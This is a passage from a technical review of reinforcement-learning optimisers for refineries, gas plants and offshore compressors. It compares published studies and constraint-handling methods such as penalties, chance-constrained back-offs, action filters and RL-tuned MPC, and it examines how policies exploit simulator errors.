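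The second version used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that restricts how far each training update can change the policy. It clipped every setting to its permitted range before use, a hard constraint. The 228 outputs and the two further limits still had only a soft penalty, now proportional to the square of the violation. A squared penalty is known to leave some incentive to exceed a limit. If exceeding the limit by v raises production by sv and incurs a penalty of kv², the net gain, sv − kv², is highest at v = s/(2k), which shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. A penalty proportional to v removes the incentive completely once its weight exceeds s. Shell's penalty multiplier grew with every training iteration, so the incentive weakened but did not disappear.

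The benchmark was a conventional optimiser run on the same model. In the first two rows below, the catalyst activities stayed fixed. In the other two, the policy was trained on 70 sets of activities and tested on 30 new ones.

| Version | Policy, tonnes a day | Conventional optimiser, tonnes a day | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, best result | 8.84 | 9.35 | 5.5% |
| PPO, median of 10 runs | 9.15 | 9.35 | 2.1% |
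| PPO, new catalyst activities, median | 9.04 | 9.33 | 3.1% |
| The same, after manual correction | 9.18 | 9.33 | 1.6% |

The policy consistently left some of the permitted feed unused, a flaw an engineer could spot at once. The team corrected this manually by dividing the unused feed equally among the reactors, which recovered almost half of the shortfall.

Singh and colleagues also show a trained policy starting from a point outside the limits and improving it in small steps until it satisfies all of them. Only the final point would be fit to send to a plant.

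The paper lists fast computation as an advantage of RL, but at the usual RTO intervals a faster answer helps little unless the conventional solver fails to finish. It also acknowledges that steady-state optimisation does not naturally suit RL. It reports no plant trial, and its benchmark cannot reveal a fault in the model because the conventional optimiser uses the same model.

### Aramco: nine moves on a refinery model

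*Plant Wide Steady State Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Patel and Winter, covers more of the plant but addresses a smaller problem. It uses a commercial simulation model of a whole refinery, calibrated to match the refinery's steady operation. The aim was to turn more of the heavy material that would otherwise end up in fuel oil into diesel and other distillates.

An action is a small change to each of nine variables, including the outlet temperature of the furnace that feeds the vacuum column, the column's stripping steam, and the flows to the hydrocracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The reward is the resulting change in profit, calculated from product and feed flows and prices. It leaves out utilities such as fuel and steam because Patel and Winter expected them to be insignificant. The crude feed stays constant.

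The listed limits are minimum flows of three streams to fuel oil, a minimum output of jet fuel, and a range for each of the nine variables. Patel and Winter handled them with rules instead of penalties. Engineers usually know which moves to avoid near a given limit, so the program suppresses, restricts or forces moves accordingly. During exploration, the simulated refinery stayed within all the listed limits. The rules act before each move is made, as a hard constraint does, but they cover only the listed limits. The list has no limit on furnace-tube temperature or column flooding, for instance, so the ranges on the nine variables have to substitute for them.

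The program ran the simulator 1,200 times at about half a minute a run, or ten hours in all. Training on the stored results then took two minutes on a laptop. If prices change, the program can recalculate the rewards and retrain without running the simulator again.

The policy learned something narrower than the title suggests. Its nine state variables describe active limits, which the rules already deal with, so every state variable was zero in training. The program also gave no weight to future rewards. The policy therefore reduces to one fixed recommendation of which way to move each variable to raise profit. If the nine effects were independent, ten simulator runs would show the same directions, one for a base case and one for a change to each variable. Patel and Winter did not compare their method with a conventional solver, so the value of the other 1,190 runs is unclear.

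The recommended moves make sense to a refinery engineer. The policy raised the furnace temperature by 1 °F, cut the steam by 1,600 pounds an hour and sent an extra 1,000 barrels a day of each of three streams to the diesel hydrotreater and the hydrocracker. Patel and Winter used the simulator to estimate the benefit at tens of millions of dollars a year. Their future work includes presenting the moves to refinery management and auditing the benefit.

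### From the simulator towards the plant

Aramco did extend the method, though to plants that recover and separate natural gas liquids, as Bakhurji (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimization of Non-Linear Processes*. The program trains by running a detailed simulator several hundred times. Engineers then install the policy either in advisory mode or online in the control network, where it sends targets to the existing advanced process control, usually MPC.

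One application chooses how to split the gas between heat exchangers and expanders to recover the most ethane. Recovery rises and then falls as one of the splits increases, and the policy found the peak. Another sets two product impurities as five prices change, within four limits on the heating and cooling duties of two columns. When steam becomes more expensive, it recommends a less pure product. Bakhurji calls the applications successful, but the abstract gives no measured gain from a plant and doesn't specify which installations were advisory and which were online. Aramco's Fadhili gas plant is a better-known case of RL in operation.

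Bakhurji names further training on live plant data as the next step. *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control* (2023) describes such a scheme for a machine that generates power from low-grade heat. The scheme trains the policy on a surrogate, then on the real system until the effect of the mismatch between the two has diminished, and then freezes the policy. The paper warns that severe mismatch can cause unsafe behaviour. The plant would be exposed to that behaviour during the second stage.

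Aramco's more recent public refinery work is in planning. Zawya's 2026 article *Emerson, Aramco deploy AI for improved refining performance* reports that Aramco uses hybrid models, fitted to thousands of simulator runs, to predict yields for its planners. These models don't use RL or automatically control a unit. Shell doesn't appear to have published a plant trial of its policy.

### Adding a learned correction to RTO

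A more cautious design keeps the conventional optimiser and lets RL adjust its answer. The setpoint sent to the plant is

u = u(RTO) + Δu

where u(RTO) is the conventional solution and Δu is the policy's correction. Unlike steady-state RTO, the policy can use measurements taken while the plant is still moving, so it can respond between RTO runs. Abbas (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, gives the general motive: in safety-critical processes random exploration is impractical, and engineers do not want to replace a working controller with a black box. Modifier adaptation also corrects RTO with plant data, but it corrects the model before the optimiser runs, whereas here the policy changes the optimiser's answer.

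Faria et al. tested this combination on oil and gas processes. They simulated mismatch by giving the RTO model the wrong structure and by adding noise and uncertain parameters to the simulated plant. The corrected setpoints gave more profit than those from RTO alone. On average, the method needed one eleventh of the computation of dynamic RTO, which optimises using a dynamic model. The abstract gives no figure for the extra profit and no information on whether the size of the correction was limited.

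If Δu has no bound, the policy can override the conventional optimiser completely, and the combination is no safer than RL alone. Even a bounded correction can break a limit, because the most profitable setpoint is often right at one. For example, if RTO sets a furnace to its maximum of 400 °C, a correction of up to 3 °C can still take it to 403 °C. To prevent this, the program has to check the corrected setpoint against the limit. For limits on results such as product purity, that check again depends on a prediction.

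### How a policy exploits a faulty simulator

Model exploitation occurs when training favours actions that earn high rewards only because the simulator is wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls it inevitable that RL will find the tiniest inaccuracies.

In *Comparing Reinforcement Learning Methods for Real-Time Optimization of a Chemical Process* (Quah, Machalek and Powell, 2020), a neural network learned to predict the profit of a simulated stirred-tank reactor from prices, temperature and the flow of one feed. A search algorithm then looked for the settings with the highest predicted profit. The network's predictions explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in profit, the usual measure of accuracy, but they overestimated profit by almost $3 a minute on average at the settings the search chose. The chosen feed flows ranged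 from 1.60 to 1.73 cubic metres a minute, compared with 1.63 to 1.68 for an optimiser with the correct equations.

The loss was small, with $138.37 earned a minute compared with $139.28 with the correct equations. The case involved no safety limit beyond the permitted ranges. A PPO policy earned $139.20 a minute, with an average prediction error close to zero. Quah and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its small updates, the random variation in its actions, and the way it kept testing promising actions and learning from the reward.

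That last safeguard worked because the program tested its actions on the same equations that served as the plant. PPO does not offer this protection when a policy is trained inside a faulty refinery simulator, because the policy receives the faulty reward each time it tests an action. The paper also notes that the same exploitation occurs in the algorithm used by both Aramco and Shell's first version.

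Extrapolation is one source of such errors. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) trained policies to control a fluid heated from below, which circulates in rotating cells. A surrogate fitted to random actions had almost no examples of the two-cell flow that better policies produce, so it could not predict that flow and training stalled there. A second surrogate, whose data came partly from a policy trained alongside it, learned more slowly at first but then did better. The missing data held the policy back but created no false profit. For an optimiser, the danger is a surrogate that is too optimistic where it has no data.

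Omitting equipment limits from a simulator could have a similar effect, although this is an inference, since none of these studies documents a case. A distillation column floods when rising vapour stops the liquid from flowing down, and separation collapses. In a simulator that computes separation but not flooding, more reflux and steam always give a purer product. A policy trained on it would push the column towards flooding whenever the added purity was worth more than the extra steam costs.

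The risk from solver failures is also an inference. A process simulator repeats its calculation until the balances close. If it stops early, it may return flows that do not add up, such as 104 tonnes of product from 100 tonnes of feed. A reward calculated from those flows would include four tonnes that do not exist, so training would favour the settings at which the solver fails.

*Synthesis of separation processes with reinforcement learning* (2022) connected RL to Aspen, a widely used commercial simulator, to design separation plants. In two series of about 10,000 episodes each, convergence errors occurred in 0.03 per cent of runs or fewer, but 24 per cent of runs in one series and 35 per cent in the other converged only with warnings. A result with a warning may still be correct, so someone has to decide which results the program may learn from. Aramco's team removed bad data and outliers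 before training, which should catch gross failures but may miss those that look plausible.

### Tests and defences

Quah and colleagues found the fault by comparing predicted with actual profit at the settings the optimiser had chosen. Engineers don't know the actual profit before they deploy a policy in a plant, but they can run the chosen settings on a second, independently built model. If the first model predicts a gain of $5 a minute over present operation and the second predicts $1, the $4 difference may come from a fault in the first. The engineers also run both models on randomly selected settings to check whether they differ everywhere. If the models agree on average at the random settings, but the first consistently predicts higher profit at the settings the policy chooses, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the first model.

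The second model has to be independent of the first in the parts that affect the result. A surrogate fitted to the first simulator reproduces its errors, and two commercial simulators can share the same data on how liquids boil. Neither the Shell nor the Aramco paper reports such a replay.

Some checks need only one model. Engineers can restart the solver from a different initial guess with a tighter tolerance, and recalculate the mass balance outside the simulator. They can also move each setpoint slightly and check how the calculated profit changes. Real profit usually changes smoothly near an optimum, so a sharp peak suggests a numerical fault.

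Other defences change the training. Quah and colleagues suggest training two networks and using the lower of their profit predictions. That helps when the networks err in different places, but Dake and colleagues' networks made similar predictions that were still wrong about the optimum. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes an earlier method, MOReL, that ends a simulated run with a penalty wherever the model is very uncertain, so that the policy learns to stay in conditions covered by the data. This depends on a good estimate of the uncertainty. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* treats training as a contest in which one player searches for policies that exploit the simulator and the other corrects the simulator against them.

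### Commercial neural optimisers

The American company Imubit sells closed-loop optimisers built in this way. The best public evidence from a refiner is *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (Legrande and McCloud, 2025), an article in the trade magazine PTQ. Legrande works for Big West Oil, which runs a 36,000-barrel-a-day refinery in Utah, and McCloud works for Imubit. The article therefore confirms that a refinery uses the product in closed loop, but it is not an independent assessment.

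The simulator is a neural network fitted to years of plant history. An RL policy trains on it through hundreds of thousands of simulated runs, within user-defined limits. An on-site copy of the policy, isolated from the training system, then sends its output to the plant's advanced control or DCS. The article lists continuous model updates among Imubit's services but gives no update frequency for either the simulator or the installed policy, so it is unclear whether the simulator counts as live.

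Legrande and McCloud acknowledge that if setpoints have hardly moved in the past, the model cannot learn their full effect. Big West also had to change how it stored data, because compression had removed detail the model needed. Yet the training includes hypothetical scenarios as well as recorded ones, and the model is most likely to extrapolate in the hypothetical ones. Senior operators checked the model's predictions, and operators can switch the optimiser off.

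The first application controls a column that separates butane and lighter material from gasoline. The column had run almost constantly near or beyond flooding, and according to the PTQ article its throughput rose by 2 per cent. In another column, the refinery had kept the flash point of diesel, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, 5 to 10 °F above the minimum. Legrande and McCloud report that the operators gradually reduced that margin by about 4 to 5 °F. They relied on a continuous estimate of flash point calculated from other measurements, so an error in the estimate could now use up more of the remaining margin. The article gives no comparison period and no count of limit violations or shutdowns.

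Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* describes a controller that writes to the plant's control system minute by minute, within limits that engineers set. Imubit claims margin gains of up to $0.25 to $0.50 a barrel, which would be about $3.3 million to $6.6 million a year at a refinery of Big West's size. It names Marathon Petroleum, Chevron and Citgo among its customers, but the list doesn't show which units run in closed loop or what they gained. Imubit (2025) announced a project at the Swedish refiner Preem's Lysekil site and gave aims but no results.

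The chemical company Evonik started more cautiously. In GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026), the two companies describe an evaluation in which the models provide information to operators and engineers but do not control anything. Evonik will decide whether to deploy them only after reviewing the results under its own safety procedures.

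## Offshore gas compression in simulation: soft penalties and exceeded temperature limits

In some offshore fields, such as those in Brazil's pre-salt reservoirs, the natural gas contains a lot of carbon dioxide (CO₂). The platform has to separate the CO₂, export the treated gas and pump the rest back underground, and each of these jobs needs compressors. Compression heats the gas, so each compressor stage has a limit on its discharge (outlet) temperature. In *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*, Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to coordinate such a system and measured how often it exceeded those limits.

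The learned optimiser never acted on a plant. The team modelled a real platform and call the result a simplified digital twin, but the simulator was not live because it took in no measurements from running equipment. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras helped fund the work.

### The platform and the policy

A membrane splits the gas into a treated stream and a CO₂-rich stream, and a bypass lets some of the gas go around it. One train, or series of compressors, exports the treated gas. A second, with four stages, compresses the CO₂-rich gas, and a third injects gas into the reservoir. The trains share pipes, so a change in one alters the pressures and flows in the others. The CO₂ train's inlet pressure also affects how well the membrane separates the gas.

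The simulator advances in 0.1-second steps. For each compressor stage, it uses a performance map to find the operating point, then calculates the efficiency, power and discharge temperature. It also tracks the pressure in vessels and pipes, the flow through valves, and the effect of gas composition on the compressors.

PI controllers hold the pressures and flows at their setpoints, and the anti-surge loops work as usual. The policy sits above them in the supervisory layer and cannot override the controllers or the protection. At each step it may change five setpoints by a limited amount: the bypass flow, the inlet and outlet pressures of the export train, and the inlet pressures of the CO₂ and injection trains.

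The policy receives 28 inputs, including the time, pressures, flows, indicators of compressor speed, one valve opening and the flows through the anti-surge recycle valves. Only two are discharge temperatures, those of the second export stage and the fourth CO₂ stage.

The reward has three main parts. The first penalises deviations of pressures and export flow from their targets, with extra weight on the CO₂ pressures. The second penalises setpoints far from their normal values, and the third penalises high discharge temperatures. Smaller penalties discourage gas recycling, use of one of the valves and large setpoint changes.

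The temperature limits for the four CO₂ stages are 400, 440, 420 and 420 K (about 127, 167, 147 and 147 °C). The reward applies all temperature limits as soft penalties, which grow steeply only after a soft margin of 5 K. The CO₂ stages have a weight of 6 in this part of the reward, and the other trains have weights of 1 or 2.

Torraca Neto and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, the algorithm used in the second version of Shell's study. Training consisted of 200 simulated runs of 300 seconds each and took about 77 minutes on an ordinary workstation. They kept the policy with the best average reward, a choice that can favour a policy that breaks more limits but tracks its targets better.

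### Better tracking, more overheating

In the test, the flow of gas from the wells suddenly rises by 20 kg/s 400 seconds into the run, which raises pressures and temperatures in all the trains. The study compares the policy with PI controllers with fixed setpoints and with nonlinear MPC, which uses the full nonlinear simulator to make predictions.

| Measure | Policy compared with fixed-setpoint PI | Policy compared with nonlinear MPC |
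|---|---|---|
| Total tracking error | about 54% lower | within about 4–5% |
| Tracking error weighted by time | about 56% lower | within about 4–5% |
| Average compressor power | slightly higher | about 7% higher |
| Size of setpoint changes, squared and summed | not applicable | about 57% lower |
| Number of temperature violations | higher | about 80–90% higher |
| Total size of temperature violations | higher | about 40% higher |
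| Computing time | similar | about 55 times less |

The time-weighted error gives more weight to errors that persist late in the run. The policy did well on both measures because it reacted strongly at first and then settled. Those early moves also produced larger temperature swings, which exceeded the limit most often at the third CO₂ stage.

The policy committed more violations than the MPC, but they were about a quarter smaller on average (1.4/1.85 ≈ 0.76). The comparison with PI matters more for safety. Leaving the setpoints alone caused fewer and smaller violations than letting the policy adjust them, so the optimiser improved coordination but worsened temperature control.

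The team trained and tested the policy on the same simulator, so a mismatch between training and test environments cannot explain these violations. The simulator had no sensor noise, worn valves or ageing equipment, which a real platform would add to the existing problems.

### What the comparison can support

The published comparison uses one policy, trained from one random starting point, and one disturbance. With only one policy, it cannot show how much the number of temperature violations depends on chance in training. Konow trained 100 policies for each setting in the Williams-Otto experiments, and even with the longest training, about 30 of the 100 were outside the limits.

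The timing of the test is also a problem, because training runs ended at 300 seconds and the disturbance came at 400. The training as described therefore never included this disturbance that late. The policy also received the time as an input, so in the test it had to act on time values it had never encountered. Torraca Neto and colleagues do not test whether this contributed to the strong early moves, which they could do by removing the time input or training on longer runs.

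The MPC was a weak benchmark. Every 0.6 seconds it tried 16 random sequences of setpoint changes on the simulator and used the best four to choose its next move. Each sequence had two moves for each of five setpoints, and 16 samples cover very little of that ten-dimensional space. The MPC also looked only eight steps ahead. A gradient-based solver or a larger sample might have found better moves, so coming within 5 per cent of this MPC does not show that the policy was close to the best possible.

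The MPC used the same reward as the policy, so its temperature limits were also soft, and it exceeded them too. The study does not include an MPC with hard temperature constraints, which is the comparison a plant engineer would most want.

The gain over PI may be smaller on a platform, where operators would probably change some setpoints after a lasting increase of 20 kg a second. The PI controllers in the test kept the old setpoints throughout.

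### Why the limits did not hold

The bounds on the policy's actions restrict how far a setpoint can move in one step. They don't restrict the temperature that results from a series of steps. If a program may lower a pressure setpoint by 1 kPa at each step and acts ten times a second, it can lower it by 100 kPa in ten seconds. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

For a single compressor stage, the discharge temperature is roughly

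T(out) = T(in) × [p(out) / p(in)]^m

where p is pressure and m depends on the gas and the compressor's efficiency. Suppose gas enters at 310 K, the stage triples its pressure, and m is 0.25. The gas leaves at about 408 K. If the inlet pressure falls by 10 per cent while the outlet pressure stays the same, the gas leaves at about 419 K. A modest change in a pressure setpoint can use up most of a temperature margin, even though the pressure itself is well within its permitted range.

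Small steps also make the policy slower to move away from the temperature limit. If a disturbance heats the gas quickly, the bound on step size prevents the large, immediate correction that may be needed. If flow increases suddenly, some violation may be unavoidable by the time the policy can react.

The controllers below the policy do not prevent overheating. A PI loop holds whatever pressure setpoint it receives, including one that overheats the gas. The anti-surge loops protect against low flow, not heat. A high-temperature trip could protect the machine, but only by shutting it down.

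The soft penalties allowed violations to increase the total reward. Suppose a fast correction keeps a stage 2 K too hot for ten seconds, at a penalty of one point a second, but avoids 30 points of tracking error. The total reward is 20 points higher with the violation, so training reinforces the action that causes it. An engineer can raise the penalty until this violation no longer increases the reward, but other disturbances will create different trade-offs. A very large penalty can also make training unstable or the policy too cautious.

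The description suggests that the 5 K soft margin begins at the limit. If so, it weakened the deterrent further, because a stage with a limit of 420 K could run at 423 K without reaching the steep part of the penalty.

Another likely cause is the choice of inputs. The third CO₂ stage exceeded its temperature limit most often, but its temperature was not among the policy's 28 inputs. The training penalty depended on this temperature, which the policy had to infer from pressures, flows and the temperature of the next stage.

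The discount factor, which reduces the weight of rewards at each later step, may also have had an effect. It was 0.99 in the study, so if the policy acted every 0.1 seconds, a penalty 30 seconds away counted for only about 5 per cent of an immediate one. Training would then favour a quick pressure correction even if it caused overheating half a minute later. The study does not separate these causes, and it lists hard constraints as future work.

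### Letting training set the price of a violation

With Lagrange multipliers, the engineer chooses how much violation to allow instead of choosing the penalty weight. The training program maximises

average reward − λ × (average violation − allowed violation)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of violation and plays the same part as μ in the conditions for an optimum. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ. The update raises λ if the average violation was above the allowance and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average was under the allowance. If training converges, the policy meets the allowance without anyone having to guess the right λ.

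The result depends on what the constraint averages. If the average temperature must be at most 420 K, half the runs can reach 425 K as long as the other half stay at 415 K. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) loosely describes this as breaking the limit half the time. A constraint on the average number of violations is much stricter, because cool runs cannot offset hot ones. But it is still an average over simulated runs and does not prevent an individual bad action.

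Petsagkourakis and colleagues also object that adjusting the multipliers can cause numerical problems when there are many limits and different ones matter in different runs. The offshore system fits that description, since a disturbance may overheat one stage and a later setpoint change may overheat another.

The method assumes that violations occur as often in the simulator as in the plant. If the plant runs hotter than the simulator, a λ that was high enough in training will be too low in operation, and the installed policy will not correct it.

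### Keeping a margin from the limit

The size of a back-off can come from a chance constraint, which requires the plant to stay within the limit with a stated probability, for example

P(T ≤ 420 K) ≥ 0.99

Suppose random disturbances make a stage's temperature vary around its target in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 3 K. Only 1 per cent of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. To keep the temperature from exceeding the limit more than 1 per cent of the time, the target must therefore be 2.33 × 3, or about 7 K, below the limit, at 413 K. With no margin, the temperature would be above the limit half the time.

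Now suppose the plant runs 5 K hotter than the model. The controller aims for 413 K, but the true average is 418 K, only 2 K below the limit. That margin is two thirds of a standard deviation, so for a normal distribution the chance of exceeding the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 25 per cent. The average is still below 420 K, so a display of average temperature would not reveal the problem.

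If the error is steady and a reliable thermometer measures it, an engineer can correct the model by 5 K, as modifier adaptation does for constraint values, and bring the chance back to 1 per cent. If the error is unknown but cannot exceed 5 K, the safe margin is 7 + 5 = 12 K. The target then falls to 408 K, and the plant loses some production even when the model is right.

The 7 K margin also assumes a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality works for any distribution with a known average and standard deviation, but for a 1 per cent risk it requires a margin of almost ten standard deviations, or about 30 K, which would put the target at 390 K. Even then, the 1 per cent limit may not hold if the assumed average is wrong.

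A 1 per cent risk at each moment also adds up. If a run had ten independent moments at which the stage might overheat, the chance of at least one violation would be about 10 per cent. Keeping that chance near 1 per cent would require a risk of only about 0.1 per cent at each moment, and so a margin of about 9 K. Temperatures a few seconds apart are not independent, so the true figure for a compressor would be between these cases. A joint chance constraint avoids the approximation by setting one probability for meeting every limit throughout the run.

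Petsagkourakis and colleagues turn a joint chance constraint into RL training as follows:

1. Train a policy with no back-offs.
2. Simulate it many times with random disturbances and uncertain parameters, and use the spread of the results to choose initial back-offs.
3. Retrain the policy with penalties that begin at the tightened limits.
4. Simulate again and count the runs that stay within every real limit at every step. Then calculate a cautious lower estimate of the true proportion, because a finite set of runs may have been lucky.
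5. Adjust the back-offs and retrain until the lower estimate is as close as possible to the required probability.

The method still uses soft penalties. It works better than an ordinary penalty because the policy can slightly exceed the tightened limit without reaching the real one, and because the method includes a check on the number of violations instead of relying on the penalty weight to prevent them.

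The study tested back-offs on a simulated batch of cyanobacteria that produce a blue pigment. With known equations and uncertain parameters, back-offs raised the share of 1,000 runs that stayed within all limits from 51 to 100 per cent, against a goal of 99, and lowered the final product concentration by about 2 per cent. A second test replaced the equations with a Gaussian process fitted to data from only eight batches. Back-offs then raised the share from 24 to 97 per cent, against a goal of 95, but lowered the product concentration by about 11 per cent.

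### A test with a wrong model

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) used different models for training and for the simulated plant. The plant was a set of equations for microalgae that produce the pigment lutein, with several parameters varying randomly from run to run. The policy trained on Gaussian processes fitted to 32 simulated batches. It chose the light and the nitrate feed once a day for six days, within limits on biomass, nitrate and the ratio of product to biomass.

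The method used the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates to set the back-offs, which are safety margins on the constraints. It calculated initial margins with Cantelli's inequality, then reduced them by trial and error to avoid excessive caution. It also used the estimates to reduce the reward for operating where the model was uncertain, which discouraged the policy from exploiting model errors in regions with little data.

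The study then ran the policy and two conventional methods 500 times each on the simulated plant. The score is the final product minus small penalties for leftover nitrate and changes in the settings.

| Method | Runs within all limits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RL with back-offs | 100% | 15.23 |
| Nonlinear MPC without back-offs | 14.8% | 11.58 |
| Settings optimised in advance, without back-offs | 4.8–6.8% | 16.61–16.68 |

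The last row covers four sets of settings, each calculated for a different starting condition. The policy scored about 8 per cent lower than these settings, and all its runs stayed within the limits. MPC did badly on both measures mainly because it operated close to the limits and often could not find a solution that satisfied them.

The result supports back-offs more than it supports RL. Both conventional methods assumed average parameter values and kept no margin for error. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that MPC methods designed for uncertainty would be a stronger benchmark. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from RL and how much from the description of uncertainty.

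The mismatch was also small where the policy operated. Mowbray and colleagues estimate that it might correspond to an error of about 0.4 per cent in the predicted lutein. The policy stayed in conditions that the 32 batches described well, as the uncertainty deduction was meant to ensure. The test therefore does not show what would happen if the whole plant shifted, as in the 5 K example. Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance would probably get worse if a batch started from conditions outside the training range.

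A sample of 500 runs is also too small to confirm the target of no more than one run with a violation in 1,000. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no violations in 500 runs. Evidence for a rate of 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 runs without a violation, and it would still apply only to the simulator.

### Checking each action before it is sent

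An action filter sits between the policy and the controllers. It predicts the result of the proposed action and lets the action through if the prediction is within the limits. Otherwise it either blocks the action and uses a fallback, such as the previous setpoints, or replaces it with the nearest action that passes. This replacement is called projection:

choose u to minimise (u − u(policy))², subject to predicted T(u) ≤ 420 K

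Suppose a stage is at 416 K, and the model predicts that each 1 kPa cut in inlet pressure adds 0.5 K. The policy outputs a 12 kPa reduction, which would take the stage to a predicted 422 K. The filter limits the reduction to 8 kPa, which keeps the prediction at the 420 K limit. This is a hard constraint only on the predicted temperature, so the actual temperature can still exceed 420 K if the model is wrong.

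Because the filter starts from the measured 416 K, a constant 5 K error in the model does no harm here, but an error in the slope does. If each 1 kPa really adds 0.8 K, the filtered action takes the stage to 422.4 K. The filter therefore needs a separate back-off for errors in the predicted response, and an accurate thermometer.

A filter that looks only one step ahead can act too late. If a stage is at 419.5 K and its temperature is rising fast, there may be no permitted setpoint change that keeps it below the 420 K limit. Control barrier functions address this by restricting how quickly the plant may approach the limit. If a rule lets the stage use at most 20 per cent of its remaining margin in each step, a stage at 410 K can rise to at most 412 K in the next step and 413.6 K in the one after. This still requires a model of the plant's response and actuators strong enough to follow the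 rule during the worst disturbance. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such functions with MPC.

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, object that filters and barrier functions bring back the process model that RL was supposed to make unnecessary. This objection matters less for a plant that already has a good simulator. They also point out that the nearest safe action is not always the best safe action. On the platform, for instance, two setpoint changes might cool the stage equally well, but the smaller one might reduce gas exports more.

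Their alternative trains one neural network to predict an action's total future reward and, for each limit, another to predict the worst violation from now until the end of the run. The program then picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted worst violation, plus a back-off, is zero or less for every limit. This accounts for violations beyond the next step and chooses the best permitted action instead of the nearest one. But the networks, like other surrogates, inherit the simulator's errors and add their own.

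### Using RL to tune an MPC

The last approach keeps MPC in charge of the actions and uses RL only to adjust it. Adhau (2024), in *Data-Driven Control Strategies*, a doctoral thesis at NTNU, describes an MPC with adjustable numbers in its cost, its model and its limits on the process. A learning step works like this:

1. The MPC solves its optimisation, predicts the total future cost and applies its first move.
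2. The program records the actual cost of that step and solves the MPC again from the new state.
3. It adds the actual cost to the new prediction and compares the sum with the old prediction.
4. It adjusts the numbers in the MPC to reduce the difference.

Suppose the MPC predicts a total cost of 100. The next step costs 12, and the MPC then predicts 93 for the remaining steps. The new total is 105, so the first prediction was 5 too low, and the program changes the MPC to predict a higher cost in that situation. Over time, the MPC learns to avoid situations that turn out worse than its model predicted.

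The thesis gives a theorem from earlier work that an MPC with a wrong model can still produce the best possible policy if its costs and constraints are adjusted correctly. The proof assumes that the adjustable functions are flexible enough and that the predicted costs remain finite. The theorem shows that suitable adjustments exist, but it does not guarantee that learning will find them or that the plant will stay within its limits during learning.

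An MPC tuned this way enforces its limits on every predicted move, but, like an action filter, it relies on a prediction that the plant may not follow. Learning could also loosen the limits themselves, since Adhau's formulation fixes only the bounds on the inputs. An engineer could prevent this by letting the program adjust the temperature margin but never reduce it below a fixed minimum.

On the platform, this approach would give up the policy's speed. A neural network trained to imitate the MPC would be faster but would lose the hard constraints. Adhau tested such networks on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, with and without training penalties for constraint violations. Over 5,000 runs, the largest violation of a limit on the reactor's state fell from 4.42 with plain imitation to 3.28 with penalties, and to 0.77 when the network also learned the multipliers of the MPC's constraints.

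Adhau also applied RL-tuned MPC to a laboratory rig that imitates a network of subsea oil wells, using previously recorded measurements for the tuning. The thesis reports a higher profit than with an untuned MPC. The test was physical, but the rig did not have the hazards of a gas platform.

### A newer test: whether to deploy at all

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a finished policy is safe enough to use, without changing it. It simulates the policy under sensor noise, delays, drift and other faults, concentrating on conditions near the border between passing and failing. It then estimates how often the policy would fail in the expected operating conditions and adds a statistical margin, calibrated on 500 other policies. The result is a decision to use the policy, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller instead.

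The tests used a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Of the policies the program approved, 4.4 per cent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best of the other methods. The program reached a definite decision on 88.6 per cent of policies.

How strict the approval is depends on how failure is defined. Each policy starts with a score of 1 and loses points for violations, the severity of the worst cases and slow recovery. It fails a scenario if the score drops below 0.8. Violations have a weight of 0.5, so a policy that breaks limits 20 per cent of the time loses only 0.1 for doing so. The offshore policy could therefore pass such a test despite overheating, unless the engineer made any temperature above the limit an automatic failure.

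The statistical guarantee also assumes that the new policy resembles the ones used for calibration and that the engineer has described the operating conditions correctly. For the platform, those conditions would have to include sudden increases in flow at any time, compressors that run hotter than the model predicts, and thermometers that read too low.

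## Parallel gas compressors: learning while the machines wear

Friction lowers the pressure of gas as it moves along a pipeline, and compressor stations raise it again. A station often has several compressors in parallel, connected to the same inlet and outlet pipes. A dispatch centre sets the total flow, and the station divides it among the machines. Load sharing means choosing that division, usually to minimise total power.

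On the simulated offshore platform, the compressors' performance stayed constant throughout. Real compressors collect dirt on their blades (fouling), and their parts wear. A model fitted after the last overhaul gradually becomes inaccurate, so an optimiser has to keep learning while it divides the load between them.

### Two machines, one of them worn

A compressor's power depends on its flow and its head, the work that compression adds to each kilogram of gas. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, give coefficients for a large centrifugal machine. At a head of 120 kJ/kg, they reduce to roughly

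P = 21.8 + 0.155 (m − 150) + 0.0005 (m − 150)²

where P is the power in megawatts and m is the flow in kilograms a second. At this head, the machine goes into surge below about 116.5 kg/s.

Suppose two of these machines must together deliver 300 kg/s. Each machine's marginal power, the extra power needed for one more kilogram a second, is 0.155 + 0.001 (m − 150). If one machine's marginal power is higher, moving some of its flow to the other saves power, so the best split is where the two are equal. For identical machines, that means 150 kg/s each and a total of 43.6 MW.

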